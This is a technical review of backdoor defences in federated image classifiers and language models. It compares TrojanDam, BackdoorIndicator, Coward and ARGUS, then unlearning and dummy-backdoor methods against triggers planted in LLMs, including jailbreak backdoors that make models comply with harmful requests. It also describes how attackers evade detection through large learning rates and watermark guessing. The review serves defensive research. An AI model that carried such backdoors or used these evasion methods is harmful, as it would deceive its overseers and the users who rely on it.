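Dai and colleagues define the measure as the index of a global round. If they count from the start of training, 200 images protected the model for only 158 rounds of attack and 800 images for 1,674. Either way, the protection eventually ran out in every case. The main tests stopped after 600 rounds of attack, well before the protection from the default 800 images ran out. TrojanDam delays a persistent attacker, so it protects the final model only if training finishes before the protection runs out.

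The share of kernels that the server trains has a less regular effect. With 400 flood images:

| Share of parameters trained | Round in which attack success reached 35% | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,557 | 86.81% |
| 15% | 1,910 | 87.24% |
| 20% | 1,431 | 88.59% |
| 25% | 1,369 | 89.13% |

Dai and colleagues suggest that when the server changes a larger share of the model, it needs more flood images to keep all the kernels in use. Clean accuracy still rises as the server changes more of the model, perhaps because each weight has to move less when more weights can help fit the random labels.

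The setting with 400 images and 15% appears in both tables, with 1,874 rounds and 87.62% accuracy in one and 1,910 rounds and 87.24% in the other. Small differences between rows may therefore be due to chance.

### What holds the backdoor back?

Dai and colleagues propose that the flood images make the model use otherwise redundant weights, so honest clients update these weights during training and undo the attacker's changes. In the simplified example, the defence raises $h$. The centralised gradient measurements discussed earlier are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it.

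The server's own training could also be weakening the backdoor, without any contribution from the honest clients. Backdoored networks tend to treat triggered images as unusual inputs. The server repeatedly trains the model to give unusual inputs random labels, and with ten classes, nine in ten of these labels differ from the attacker's target. This could erode the backdoor much as SEAM's forgetting step does.

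Li and colleagues provide some support for this second explanation. They planted two backdoors in turn in a network trained on CIFAR-10, the first with a warping trigger and class 1 as its target, the second with a pixel pattern and class 0. The first steadily weakened as the second took hold, much more than it did under ordinary fine-tuning, an effect they call a collision. Backdoors with the same target tend to preserve each other, so the one flood image in ten labelled with the attacker's target class might slightly help the attacker.

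An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by measuring attack success in every round just before and just after the server trains on the flood images. If most of the suppression happens in that step, the server is removing the backdoor directly. If attack success hardly changes there but grows less during the clients' training than it would without the defence, the honest clients are responsible. This matters in practice because the defence needs enough honest clients in each round to oppose the attacker only if those clients are responsible for the suppression.

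### Prevention and removal

In the main tests, the server switches TrojanDam on when the model has no backdoor, 30 rounds before the attack begins. The results therefore show how slowly a backdoor develops, but not whether TrojanDam could remove an existing one.

TrojanDam might partly remove a backdoor that is already in the model, if the server's random labels act on the backdoor directly. But the shadow images could have the opposite effect, because the server labels them with the current model's predictions. In the distillation experiments of Hong and colleagues, such predictions on outside images carried a backdoor from one network to another. If a backdoored model assigns some shadow images to the target class because they slightly resemble the trigger, training on those labels would help to preserve the backdoor. A simple test would be to let an attack succeed, remove the attacker,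 and compare how quickly the backdoor fades with and without TrojanDam.

Nobody appears to have rerun TrojanDam independently, although Dai and colleagues published their code. Li and colleagues and Kim and colleagues each tested other defences against Neurotoxin, but neither group included TrojanDam. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, with four malicious clients out of 20, Neurotoxin's attack success rate was 97.70% without a defence. Their own method, which needs ten clean images, reduced this to 0.51%, and an existing method called AlignIns reduced it to 0.35% without any server images. AlignIns was unreliable against two of the other five attacks, and when Kim and colleagues applied their method to CIFAR-10 without retuning it, the average attack success rate over six attacks was 26.13%. Both methods filter out suspicious clients, whereas TrojanDam accepts every client's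 update, so a server could in principle combine TrojanDam with either.

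## Experiments that use outside images to detect malicious clients

Most filters that servers use to detect malicious updates look for outliers, which works badly when honest clients hold very different data. Li and colleagues controlled how much the clients' data differed with a parameter α, where a smaller value gives each client a more uneven mix of classes. On CIFAR-100, the FLAME filter caught 95% of malicious updates at α = 0.6 but only 5% at α = 0.3, where it also rejected a third of the honest ones.

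In BackdoorIndicator, which Li and Dai presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024, the server adds a harmless task of its own to the model before sending it to every client. It then checks how each client's training has affected that task, rather than comparing clients with one another.

### A planted task as a test

A second backdoor tends to preserve an earlier one with the same target class, whereas ordinary training wears it away. The server therefore plants the first backdoor itself, using OOD images, and waits to see whether a client plants the second. It doesn't know the attacker's target class, so it covers every class at once. In each round:

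1. The server saves the running statistics of the global model's batch-normalisation layers.
2. It gives each OOD image a random label from the main task's classes and trains the global model on these images.
3. It restores the saved statistics and sends the model to the clients.
4. Honest clients train on their own images. An attacker also trains on triggered images.
5. For each returned model $f_i$ and each class $k$, the server measures how many of the images with planted label $k$ still receive it:

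$$A_k=\Pr\left[f_i(x)=k \;\middle|\; \text{planted label of } x = k\right].$$

6. If $A_k$ exceeds a threshold for any class, the server discards the model and takes $k$ to be the attacker's target class. The threshold was 95% when Li and colleagues examined the method.

Uneven data affect BackdoorIndicator much less than FLAME. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a single attacker planted a pixel-pattern backdoor from round 1,000. With more uneven data (α = 0.3 instead of 0.9), the share of malicious updates that BackdoorIndicator caught fell from 97.5% to 93%, while FLAME's share fell from 99% to 62%. Dai and colleagues tested nine defences against attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits. Only BackdoorIndicator and TrojanDam kept attack success near 10%, while it exceeded 99% with the other seven.

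### Attackers who erase the planted task

BackdoorIndicator's inventors, who also worked on TrojanDam, reported the most damaging results against it to show why detection was not enough. Dai and colleagues varied the attacker's learning rate while planting a blended backdoor with Neurotoxin. Each cell gives attack success without a defence, then with BackdoorIndicator.

| Clients' data | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.025 | Learning rate 0.04 |
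|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | 69.31% / 36.67% | 79.49% / 46.60% | 85.06% / 63.58% |
| α = 0.5 | 72.69% / 43.14% | 82.24% / 67.35% | 87.67% / 80.39% |
| α = 0.2 | 48.42% / 14.21% | 66.13% / 32.29% | 78.03% / 52.17% |

At the highest rate and α = 0.5, the defence lowered attack success by only seven points. Dai and colleagues explain that large steps gradually remove the planted task, so the defence mistakes the attacker's model for an honest one. Large steps also make the attacker's updates stand out more, which can help an outlier filter such as FLAME. At α = 0.9, raising the rate from 0.025 to 0.04 cut attack success against FLAME from 88.84% to 12.26%, but at α = 0.5 FLAME failed at every rate.

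BackdoorIndicator also misses attacks early in training. When an attacker took part continuously, attack success reached 40% before the detection rate stabilised. A probable reason is that all clients make large updates at that stage, and large updates can erase the planted task whether or not the client is malicious.

Timing can't explain every failure. When an attacker planted a blended backdoor with PGD, attack success against BackdoorIndicator was 43.32% in Dai and colleagues' early attack and 5.5% in Li and colleagues' later, shorter one. With Neurotoxin, the later attack succeeded more often, at 79.1% compared with 46.60% for the early one.

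### Honest clients who look guilty

Li and colleagues raise a different objection, about false alarms. Networks tend to assign OOD images to arbitrary classes with high confidence. One cause is that a typical network is linear within each region of its input space. Far from the training data, the gaps between class scores grow with distance, and large gaps mean high confidence. TrojanDam uses this tendency when it labels its shadow images, but it is a problem for BackdoorIndicator.

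Suppose the server plants 100 images with each of ten labels, and an honest client's photographs are mostly of cats. After training, the client's model might classify nearly all 1,000 images as cats. Its score $A_{\text{cat}}$ would then be close to 100%, although it has completely forgotten the planted task. Checking whether the model also classifies images with other planted labels as cats wouldn't show that the client is honest, because a backdoored model also tends to classify unfamiliar images as its target class.

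In the CIFAR-10 experiments, BackdoorIndicator rejected 23% of honest updates at α = 0.9 and 31% at α = 0.3. With nine honest clients and one attacker in a round, the 31% rate means that about three in four rejected models were honest.

Planting itself seems to worsen the models' bias on OOD images. Li and colleagues followed one client over many rounds and found that, without planting, its model stayed biased towards the same class. With planting, that class changed from round to round, and across all 100 clients the bias was stronger. They attribute this to the random labels, which can give different classes to images that look alike.

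### Coward reads the signal in reverse

Their own defence, Coward (2025), relies on the collision effect described earlier, in which a second backdoor with a different target suppresses the first. The server plants a watermark with one fixed target class and treats a client as malicious if the watermark has disappeared from the client's model. High confidence on OOD images alone therefore no longer counts against a client.

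The server trains on OOD images in two forms. The plain images get a fixed label for each of their original classes, so that every handwritten 0 might become an aeroplane and every 1 an automobile. A fifth of the images also receive a trigger, by default the slight warping of WaNet, and all of these get the watermark's class $m$, by default class 8. If $D_p$ and $D_w$ are the two sets and $w^t$ the current global model, the server minimises

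$$L(w;\,D_p)+L(w;\,D_w)+\lambda\,\|w-w^t\|_2 .$$

The fixed labels are meant to reduce the instability that random labels cause. The last term limits the change to the global model, as in TrojanDam. When a client returns its model, the server restores the batch-normalisation statistics from planting and measures the share of warped images that the model assigns to class $m$. It rejects the model if that share is below 5%.

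The 5% threshold is low enough that a model that had lost the watermark could still pass, since spreading the images evenly across ten classes would score 10%. A client falls below 5% only if its training pushes the images into other classes.

The table compares the two methods against a pixel-pattern backdoor from a single attacker. Each cell gives the share of malicious updates caught, the share of honest updates rejected and the final attack success rate.

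| Task and data | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.9 | 97.5% / 23.0% / 9.4% | 99.0% / 3.9% / 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.6 | 94.0% / 26.1% / 35.3% | 99.0% / 9.2% / 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.3 | 93.0% / 31.0% / 24.2% | 99.0% / 9.6% / 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.9 | 95.0% / 47.0% / 1.3% | 98.0% / 2.9% / 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.6 | 81.0% / 47.8% / 56.1% | 100.0% / 4.3% / 1.0% |
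| CIFAR-100, α = 0.3 | 76.0% / 43.6% / 46.8% | 98.0% / 8.6% / 1.0% |

Coward raises far fewer false alarms than BackdoorIndicator, but the set-up somewhat exaggerates the difference. Both methods used handwritten characters as their OOD images. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, switching to CIFAR-100 photographs lowered BackdoorIndicator's false-alarm rate from 24.0% to 14.2%, while random noise raised it to 57.4%. Coward's rate was 7.3% with characters, 6.7% with photographs and 12.7% with noise. Coward's watermark also happened to use class 8, which gave the lowest false-alarm rate (4.0%) of the nine classes that Li and colleagues tried. Class 9 gave the highest (17.8%).

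Coward does not fully avoid prediction bias either. If an honest client's model assigns every unfamiliar image to one class other than the watermark's, the watermark's score drops towards zero and the server rejects the client. Li and colleagues argue that the trigger usually outweighs the bias, and they show honest models that misclassify the plain images but still recognise the warped ones. They also report that clients with very unbalanced data are the most likely to lose the watermark.

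When the attacker used a fainter, blended trigger and half the learning rate, Coward still caught between 94.5% and 100% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10. Its biggest gain over BackdoorIndicator was on Neurotoxin, where BackdoorIndicator caught only 52.5% of malicious updates and attack success ended at 79.1%, compared with 4.1% under Coward. The exception was Chameleon, where attack success was higher under Coward than under BackdoorIndicator (26.1% compared with 8.4%), even though Coward caught more of the malicious updates (94.5% compared with 87.0%).

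### Preservation and collision

A second backdoor preserves the first when their targets match and collides with it when the targets differ, so the two methods' seemingly opposite claims concern different cases. Li and colleagues suggest that both effects occur because networks represent different triggers as similar kinds of unusual input, so training on one trigger also affects the others. Attackers can even use OOD inputs as the triggers themselves, as in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025).

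As an invented example, suppose a planted image scores 2 for its planted class and 0 for all others. The attacker's training adds 6 points to the target-class score of triggered images and 3 to that of the planted image, because their gradients partly overlap. If the planted class is the target class, its score rises from 2 to 5, which strengthens the planted task. If it is another class, the target class now outscores it 3 to 2, and the model no longer assigns the image to its planted class.

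Evidence for the collision comes from several set-ups, all with different targets. After seeing it in the centrally trained network described earlier, Li and colleagues ran a federation in which ten clients took part in every round and one of them behaved honestly for 20 rounds before attacking. As soon as the attack began, the watermark's score in that client's model fell to almost zero, while the other nine models kept the watermark. When ten clients were drawn at random from 100, honest clients' scores varied more but mostly stayed above 50%.

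These results depend on switching between the two sets of batch-normalisation statistics. When Li and colleagues stopped switching in the central experiment, they could no longer distinguish honest from malicious training. Without switching, honest clients in the ten-client federation also struggled to keep the watermark.

The evidence for preservation is harder to interpret, because BackdoorIndicator's score can be high even if the planted task was not preserved. Li and colleagues found that one malicious client's model assigned most OOD images to the attacker's target class even when the server had not planted a task. Some of the apparent preservation may therefore be a side effect of the backdoor.

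Dai and colleagues found that BackdoorIndicator works less well when the attacker uses a high learning rate, which is also hard to reconcile with the common explanation. If training on a trigger pulls all unusual inputs towards the target class, stronger training should pull them harder and make detection easier. Perhaps larger steps teach the network to tell the attacker's trigger from other unusual inputs, or the attacker's training on clean images wipes out the planted task. Coward might fail under the same conditions, since a model that has merely forgotten the watermark can pass its test on ten classes. Its main tests only used attacker learning rates up to 0.03, so this remains open.

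The most informative experiment would keep the network, triggers and training fixed and change only whether the watermark and the attacker's backdoor target the same class. Coward's tests never match the two, because they vary the watermark over classes 1 to 9 while the attacker always targets class 0. If preservation holds, the attacker's model would keep a watermark that also targeted class 0, and so would pass. A server could draw a new watermark class every round, but with ten classes, an attacker with a fixed target would still match it about one time in ten.

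An attacker can also try to keep the watermark. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who guessed the watermark's class and trained on a similar watermark alongside the backdoor. With a new guess every round, the detection rate fell from 100% to 62.5%, but the backdoor's success rate in the local model also fell, from 98.9% to 73.9%. With a new guess every five rounds, local success was 90.4%. The two tasks can evidently coexist fairly well when a client trains on both, and constantly changing the guess may cause part of the damage to the backdoor.

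### What a missed update costs

Detection has little effect on average accuracy. Over the 14 single-client attacks in Dai and colleagues' main tests, BackdoorIndicator lowered clean accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points, whereas TrojanDam sacrifices some accuracy in every round, whether or not anyone attacks. But false alarms can do harm that the average doesn't show. If the server keeps rejecting clients with unusual data, the model may do worse on the kinds of images that only those clients have.

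The bigger difference is how the defences fail. TrojanDam accepts every malicious update and tries to limit its effect. A detector blocks most malicious updates completely, but any it misses enter the average with full weight, or more if the server has also rejected honest clients.

A backdoor attack can partly succeed even if the detector misses very few malicious updates. BackdoorIndicator detected 94% of them in the CIFAR-10 attack at α = 0.6, but attack success still reached 35.3%. If the attacker took part in all 200 rounds, the detector missed 12 updates. In the earlier one-weight example, 12 updates move the weight 72% of the way to the attacker's target if honest clients leave it alone. If the server also rejects two honest clients each time, the attacker's share rises from a tenth to an eighth and the weight moves 80% of the way.

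Attack success doesn't depend only on the number of misses, though. By the same calculation, BackdoorIndicator missed 26 of Chameleon's updates and attack success stayed at 8.4%, while Coward missed 11 and attack success reached 26.1%. Misses in quick succession, or near the end of the test, probably do more harm because honest clients have less time to undo them.

Missing some malicious updates can also make later ones harder to detect. Dai and colleagues observed this with FreqFed, a filter that compares the frequency patterns of clients' updates. Against the distributed attack, with 40% of clients malicious, FreqFed initially caught over 90% of malicious updates, but attack success still rose to about 40% by round 600. Its detection rate later dropped below 80%, and attack success passed 90%. Once the global model contains part of the backdoor, an attacker has less left to change, so the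 malicious updates look more ordinary.

Li and colleagues point out that BackdoorIndicator's planted tasks may also help to maintain a backdoor that has already got past the defence, because some of the OOD images have the attacker's target label.

The server could combine TrojanDam and BackdoorIndicator with little extra work. TrojanDam's flood images are already very similar to BackdoorIndicator's planted task, so the server would only have to check how accurately each returned model still predicts the labels of those images. The flood images would then provide some protection against malicious updates that the check misses, but the check would still raise false alarms.

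### Detection without planted images

Several defences from 2026 look for malicious clients without planting anything in the model beforehand. Kim and colleagues use the brief unlearning described earlier to disturb each client's model after the client returns it. They assume that the attacker doesn't know which clean images the server uses. BackdoorIndicator and Coward need no clean images from the main task.

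FedMAST, from *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), needs no reference images. It detects malicious clients from their submitted updates and a record of their past behaviour, so every client must keep the same pseudonym from round to round. The threat model allows the attacker to know the method but not the server's thresholds or stored history.

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) addresses false alarms in networks where clients exchange models with their neighbours and there is no central server. In its defence, ARGUS, each client searches every model it receives for a small pattern that, added to the client's own images, would make the model put them in a single class. As in BackdoorIndicator, the search alone produces many false alarms, because a neighbour with mostly cat pictures sends a model that leans towards "cat".

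ARGUS therefore has a client compare the pattern it reconstructs with those found by the sender's other neighbours, and reject the model only if enough of them match. If the model contains a real backdoor, different neighbours should reconstruct similar patterns, whereas false alarms produce dissimilar ones. Biswas and colleagues set the similarity threshold for a match before training, by simulating 10,000 pairs of random patterns and measuring how similar they are by chance. Across three image datasets, ARGUS reduced attack success from over 70% to below 7%, and its clean accuracy was within five points of that of a defence given the attackers' identities. Its main tests used small patch triggers, which suit this kind of search better than blended or semantic triggers.

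## Experiments on language models

Nearly all the experiments so far used images. Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A trigger can be an odd word, a phrase, a writing style or a sentence structure. Some language models only classify text. Generative models produce text, so an attacker can plant almost any behaviour, such as switching to French or answering requests the model normally refuses.

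### SEAM on text classifiers

Zhu, Tang and colleagues tested SEAM on text using networks from rounds 5 to 7 of the TrojAI competition. Rounds 5 and 6 contain 2,664 and 3,114 networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. The 960 networks in round 7 perform named-entity recognition, which means labelling each word as, for example, part of a person's name or a place name. The triggers were single characters such as "@", unusual words such as "cromulent", and short phrases. SEAM again used clean data equal to only about 0.1% of the training set for both forgetting and recovery.

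The table shows average Fidelity, the score that combines clean accuracy and attack success, for the infected networks.

| Round | Task | Neural Cleanse | Fine-Pruning | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sentiment | 67.27% | 64.49% | 88.30% |
| 6 | Sentiment | 64.18% | 63.39% | 89.16% |
| 7 | Named entities | 61.90% | 67.13% | 92.65% |

SEAM took less than 50 seconds per network, while the other two defences took about 40 minutes or more.

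Rounds 5 and 6 are a fairly easy test. Each network consists of a small classifier on top of a transformer, a large pretrained network that turns text into features. The transformer stayed frozen during training, so only the classifier could hold the backdoor. The task also had only two classes, so SEAM's "random" labels swapped the two classes.

Round 7 is more informative, because training changed the transformer too and there were several possible wrong labels. SEAM did best there, but Zhu, Tang and colleagues point out that these networks started out more accurate and that each sentence contains several labelled words. The transformers were BERT and three related models, all far smaller than current generative models.

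### Removing one backdoor out of eight

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked whether training a generative model to ignore one known trigger also suppresses others. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from three families: Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon, a set of English and French models. Each model had up to eight backdoors, and each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The triggers made the model:

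- switch to French, or to German;
- describe something positive, or something negative;
- write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE";
- write only in capitals, or only in lower case.

To plant the backdoors, the researchers cut off web texts after 25 to 50 words and added a trigger followed by the chosen behaviour. Each backdoor appeared in 1% of the training examples, and training lasted 50 steps. Gaperon's developers had already planted its French and German backdoors during pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six.

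Training for 20 steps on a fresh set of texts removed a backdoor. The trigger was inserted into 1% of the texts but the original continuations were kept, which taught the model to continue as if the trigger were not there. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the removal.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Most such effects were mutual, but the two fixed-sentence backdoors, "BOB" and "ALICE", were the main exceptions. Removing the other backdoors left these two working almost every time, although removing either of them weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism.

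In the larger Gaperon model, removing either the French or the German backdoor also removed the other. Removing either one weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had planted after pretraining, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors. A defence against one backdoor can therefore affect backdoors from a different stage of training.

Transfer grew stronger with a higher learning rate and with more triggered examples in the removal data. It is less clear how much transfer depends on the triggers looking alike. In one test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor hardly affected the owl one. The researchers acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any group of three rare words, but the "BOB" and "ALICE"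 backdoors had triggers of the same form and survived, so that can't be the full explanation.

Removing a backdoor reduced general ability only slightly, but planting the backdoors had already reduced it more. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the larger Qwen model's score fell from 74.7% to 70.0% during planting and was between 69.5% and 69.8% after the removals. The paper attributes the drop to further training on web text. It also says that all models stayed within half a point of the originals, but its tables contradict this. Because the paper proposes planting and removing backdoors as a defence, a defender would have to accept the losses from both stages.

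### Cross Activation Shift Distance

To explain why some removals transfer and others don't, Bouger and colleagues measured how each one changes the model's activations. They started from the backdoored model, took texts ending in a given trigger, and compared the activations of every attention head and MLP block (the two kinds of component in a transformer) before and after removal. For component $\ell$ and removal $i$, the average shift over a set of texts $D$ is

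$$\bar d_i^{(\ell)}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\delta\big(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\,h_i^{(\ell)}(x)\big),$$

where $h_0$ and $h_i$ are the activations at the last token before and after removal, and $\delta$ is a distance, usually the cosine distance. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) between removals $i$ and $j$ adds up the differences over all components:

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}(D)=\sum_\ell\left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}(D)-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}(D)\right| .$$

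Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has two components and that removing the French backdoor directly shifts them by 0.8 and 0.1 on French-triggered text. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.7 and 0.1, the distance between the German and French removals is 0.1. If removing the "BOB" backdoor shifts them by 0.1 and 0.4, its distance from the French removal is 1.0. The hypothesis is that removing the German backdoor will also suppress the French one, but removing "BOB" will not.

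In the larger Llama model, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor ended with a CASD below 300, while the unsuccessful ones stayed higher. Attack success usually remained high until CASD fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply. Across all backdoors and training steps, the rank correlation between CASD and attack success (where 1 means the two always rise together) was 0.875 to 0.959 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

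The correlation is weaker within individual backdoors. For the smallest Llama model, the eight separate correlations average 0.66, compared with 0.875 for the pooled data. The correlation also depends on the choice of distance, and using Euclidean distance lowers the pooled figure for the larger Qwen model from 0.904 to 0.725.

CASD also ignores the direction of a shift. If two removals turn a component's activations 90 degrees in opposite directions, CASD treats the shifts as identical because their cosine distances are equal.

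A bigger problem is that a low CASD could result from the transfer. Once the French trigger stops working, for whatever reason, the model continues French-triggered text in English, so its activations will resemble those of a model that has unlearned the French backdoor directly. A stronger test would measure CASD in the first few steps, while the backdoor still works, and check whether it predicts which backdoors will eventually fail. Even if it does, defenders can't compute CASD for an unknown backdoor, because this requires texts that contain the trigger.

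### How this relates to training on outside images

Like OOD images, the removal data contain something that hardly ever occurs in normal inputs. However, TrojanDam gives its flood images random labels, whereas the correct label for a triggered text is known, since it is the original continuation.

In the linear theory, both approaches produce large residuals, but here the residuals come from the model's errors on correctly labelled examples, so training can produce large updates without teaching the model anything false. However, the defender needs a phrase that already makes the model misbehave.

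Because the control run contained no trigger phrases, the study doesn't show what effect unusual text would have without a backdoor attached to it. A closer counterpart to OOD training would be to insert three rare words that had never served as a trigger and keep the normal continuation. If those words already had no effect on the model's output, the residual would be small, and the theory predicts that training on them would change little.

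### Planting a backdoor in order to remove another

A defender who doesn't know an attacker's trigger can plant a backdoor with a trigger of their own and then train the model to ignore it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests. The defender first trains the model to comply with harmful requests that contain a dummy trigger, the word "BadMagic", then trains it to refuse those same requests. Each stage used 200 examples with the dummy trigger, and the planting stage also included refusals of harmful requests without it.

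The table shows attack success for three unknown triggers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The middle column is a baseline that trains on refusals without planting anything.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Refusals only | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 7.07% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 2.02% |

Results for Qwen and Mistral models were similar, with attack success rates of at most 3.03%. These rates come from single runs on 99 requests, and any response without a typical refusal phrase counts as a successful attack. The Mistral model's helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10, while the other two models' scores held steady or rose slightly.

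Iwahana and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared internal mechanisms. They compared trigger-activated changes (the differences a trigger makes to the activations) and found cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type in the middle and later layers, and 0.6 to 0.8 between triggers of different types.

The results also hint that unfamiliar text can partly activate an unknown backdoor. Before the defender planted anything, adding "BadMagic" to harmful requests raised compliance from 5.05% to 33.33% in the Llama model whose real trigger was a random string. In the models with a style or sentence-structure trigger, the same word raised compliance by at most about seven points. The model with the random-string trigger had apparently learned to respond to nonsense words in general. If so, training it to refuse harmful requests containing "BadMagic" might weaken that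 backdoor even without the planting stage, but the paper doesn't test this.

The method works much less well when the defender wrongly guesses the backdoor's behaviour. When the dummy backdoor made the model begin its answer with an insult, removing it lowered the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor from 79.80% to 61.62% in Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% in Qwen, but did not help in Mistral. This seems to conflict with the transfer between languages and letter case that Bouger and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the insult backdoor used harmless requests, so removing it did not train the model to refuse harmful ones.

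*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a planted behaviour unlike the attacker's. Its defence, Locphylax, plants two triggers that both produce the irrelevant answer "What can I say", and an extra loss term pulls the triggers' representations together in the last layer. Locphylax then trains the model to answer correctly when either trigger is present. In the main tests, the model judged film reviews, and the attacker's trigger made it begin its answer with "Aha".

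After the defence, average attack success was 2.92% to 5.88% in three models, compared with 41.47% to 90.29% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples. A sentence-structure trigger was harder to remove and still succeeded 23.07% of the time. Lin and colleagues explain that the planted answer, "What can I say", overwrites the attacker's, so the unknown trigger starts to produce it too. They say that correcting the model's response to the planted triggers then also corrects its response to the unknown one. The overwriting resembles the collision between backdoors that Coward uses to detect malicious clients.

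A related defence keeps its planted trigger permanently. In *P2P*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a harmless trigger to 20–30% of the training examples and give these examples a new set of labels, so that "negative" might become class 2 and "positive" class 3. Each new label corresponds to a fixed original label, so the model still learns the main task. Users then add the harmless trigger to every input and read off the new labels. On film reviews, this reduced the success of six attacks on a Llama model from nearly 100% to between 4.06% and 10.7%. The attacker's examples remain in the training set, and an input without the harmless trigger is not protected.

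### Random labels and generative models

None of these studies trains a large generative model on random labels, and the method appears to be untested on such models. The first stage of Locphylax comes closest. It trains the model to give a deliberately irrelevant answer to trigger text chosen by the defender, but the answer is always the same rather than random.

SEAM would need changes before it could be tested on a generative language model, which chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary at every step. With 100,000 tokens, SEAM's stopping rule would continue the forgetting stage until accuracy fell below 0.002%, by which point the model might have lost most of its ability to use language. Recovery would also be harder, because a small set of texts covers only a fraction of what a generative model can do, whereas a few thousand labelled photographs can restore a ten-class image classifier.

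In a milder version, the defender could shuffle the responses in a small clean dataset, so that each request is paired with a fluent answer to a different one. The defender would train the model on these pairs until its answers no longer match the requests, then retrain it on the correct pairs. Repeating the procedure with unrelated text in place of the requests would show whether out-of-distribution data offer any advantage.

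## How far the published evaluations can be compared

Readers can't directly compare the published results for SEAM, distillation and TrojanDam, because the researchers used different data, attacks and measures of success. In November 2025, Abad and colleagues documented this problem across the field by reviewing 183 papers on backdoor defences and rerunning 16 of the methods.

### What the 183 papers tested

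All but two of the papers appeared at nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. They most often used three datasets, one to three types of network and one to five attacks. Patch and blended attacks, both from 2017, were the most common. The five most common attacks and the five defences most often used for comparison all date from 2021 or earlier. A new defence could therefore outperform every other defence in its paper without being tested against a recent attack or compared with a recent defence.

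About 20% of the papers used ImageNet. The review's introduction says that over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while its conclusion says that 73% used only those datasets. The introduction's claim is more likely to be correct, since papers typically used three datasets.

Many papers also left out basic results. About 65% of the papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported attack success, but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. Only about 5% gave running times, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a network without a backdoor.

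The review is also inconsistent about adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it. Its introduction says researchers almost never test them, but by its own count, about 58% of the papers include an adaptive attacker. The count is the better guide, although it doesn't measure how hard those attackers tried.

### Rerunning the defences

Abad and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using five attacks, four architectures and each defence's default settings. On ImageNet, only Metasift, which selects a clean subset of the data before training, combined high clean accuracy with attack success near zero. The other defences either left the backdoor working or ruined the network's clean accuracy.

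These results probably underestimate some defences, as Abad and colleagues acknowledge, because a researcher who deployed one on ImageNet would tune it first. The experiments also leave out CIFAR-10, so they don't directly check the results that most papers report. Some of the attacks were weak even before any defence was applied. On CIFAR-100, the blended attack succeeded only 37% to 51% of the time on the three undefended convolutional networks, so a low success rate afterwards is not entirely due to the defence.

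In ten repetitions of one experiment, a patch attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy hardly varied for most defences, but attack success fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A gap of a few points between two single runs may therefore be due to chance. Pang and colleagues trained 14 networks per attack, so their results are less vulnerable to this problem than most.

As with SEAM, Abad and colleagues reviewed the papers on Pang and colleagues' distillation, OTBR and BackdoorIndicator but did not rerun the methods.

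### What BackdoorBench standardises

A shared benchmark could remove many of these differences. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides common code for preparing the data, planting the backdoor, applying the defence and scoring the result. Anyone can download the same poisoned data and backdoored networks to test a new defence. The 2024 version implements 20 attacks and 32 defences. Its main evaluation tests 16 of the defences against 12 of the attacks, on four datasets and four architectures, with five shares of poisoned data.

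None of the benchmark's 32 defences trains a network on random labels or OOD images, and none is designed for federated learning. The benchmark sorts defences by whether they need the backdoored network, some clean data or the poisoned training set, and has no category for defences that use outside images. The defence most similar to SEAM is Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, which also makes the network unlearn and recover.

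BackdoorBench shows why a common test has to fix the strength of an attack as well as its name. Against fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse, attack success typically rose with the share of poisoned data and then dropped sharply. Wu and colleagues examined this for fine-tuning and a label-consistent attack. The backdoor survived much better with 5% of the data poisoned than with 10%. The network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly at 5%, compared with 92% at 10%. This fits the small-residual explanation, since the more heavily poisoned network had more errors to learn from. Two papers could therefore test the same attack at 5% and 10% and draw opposite conclusions about fine-tuning.

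### The test conditions side by side

The table gives the main conditions for five methods that use random labels, outside images or both. The data sizes are for CIFAR-10, and the BackdoorIndicator row describes its tests in the TrojanDam study.

| Method | Auxiliary data | True labels needed | Backdoor present at the start | Main attacks | Main networks | Metric |
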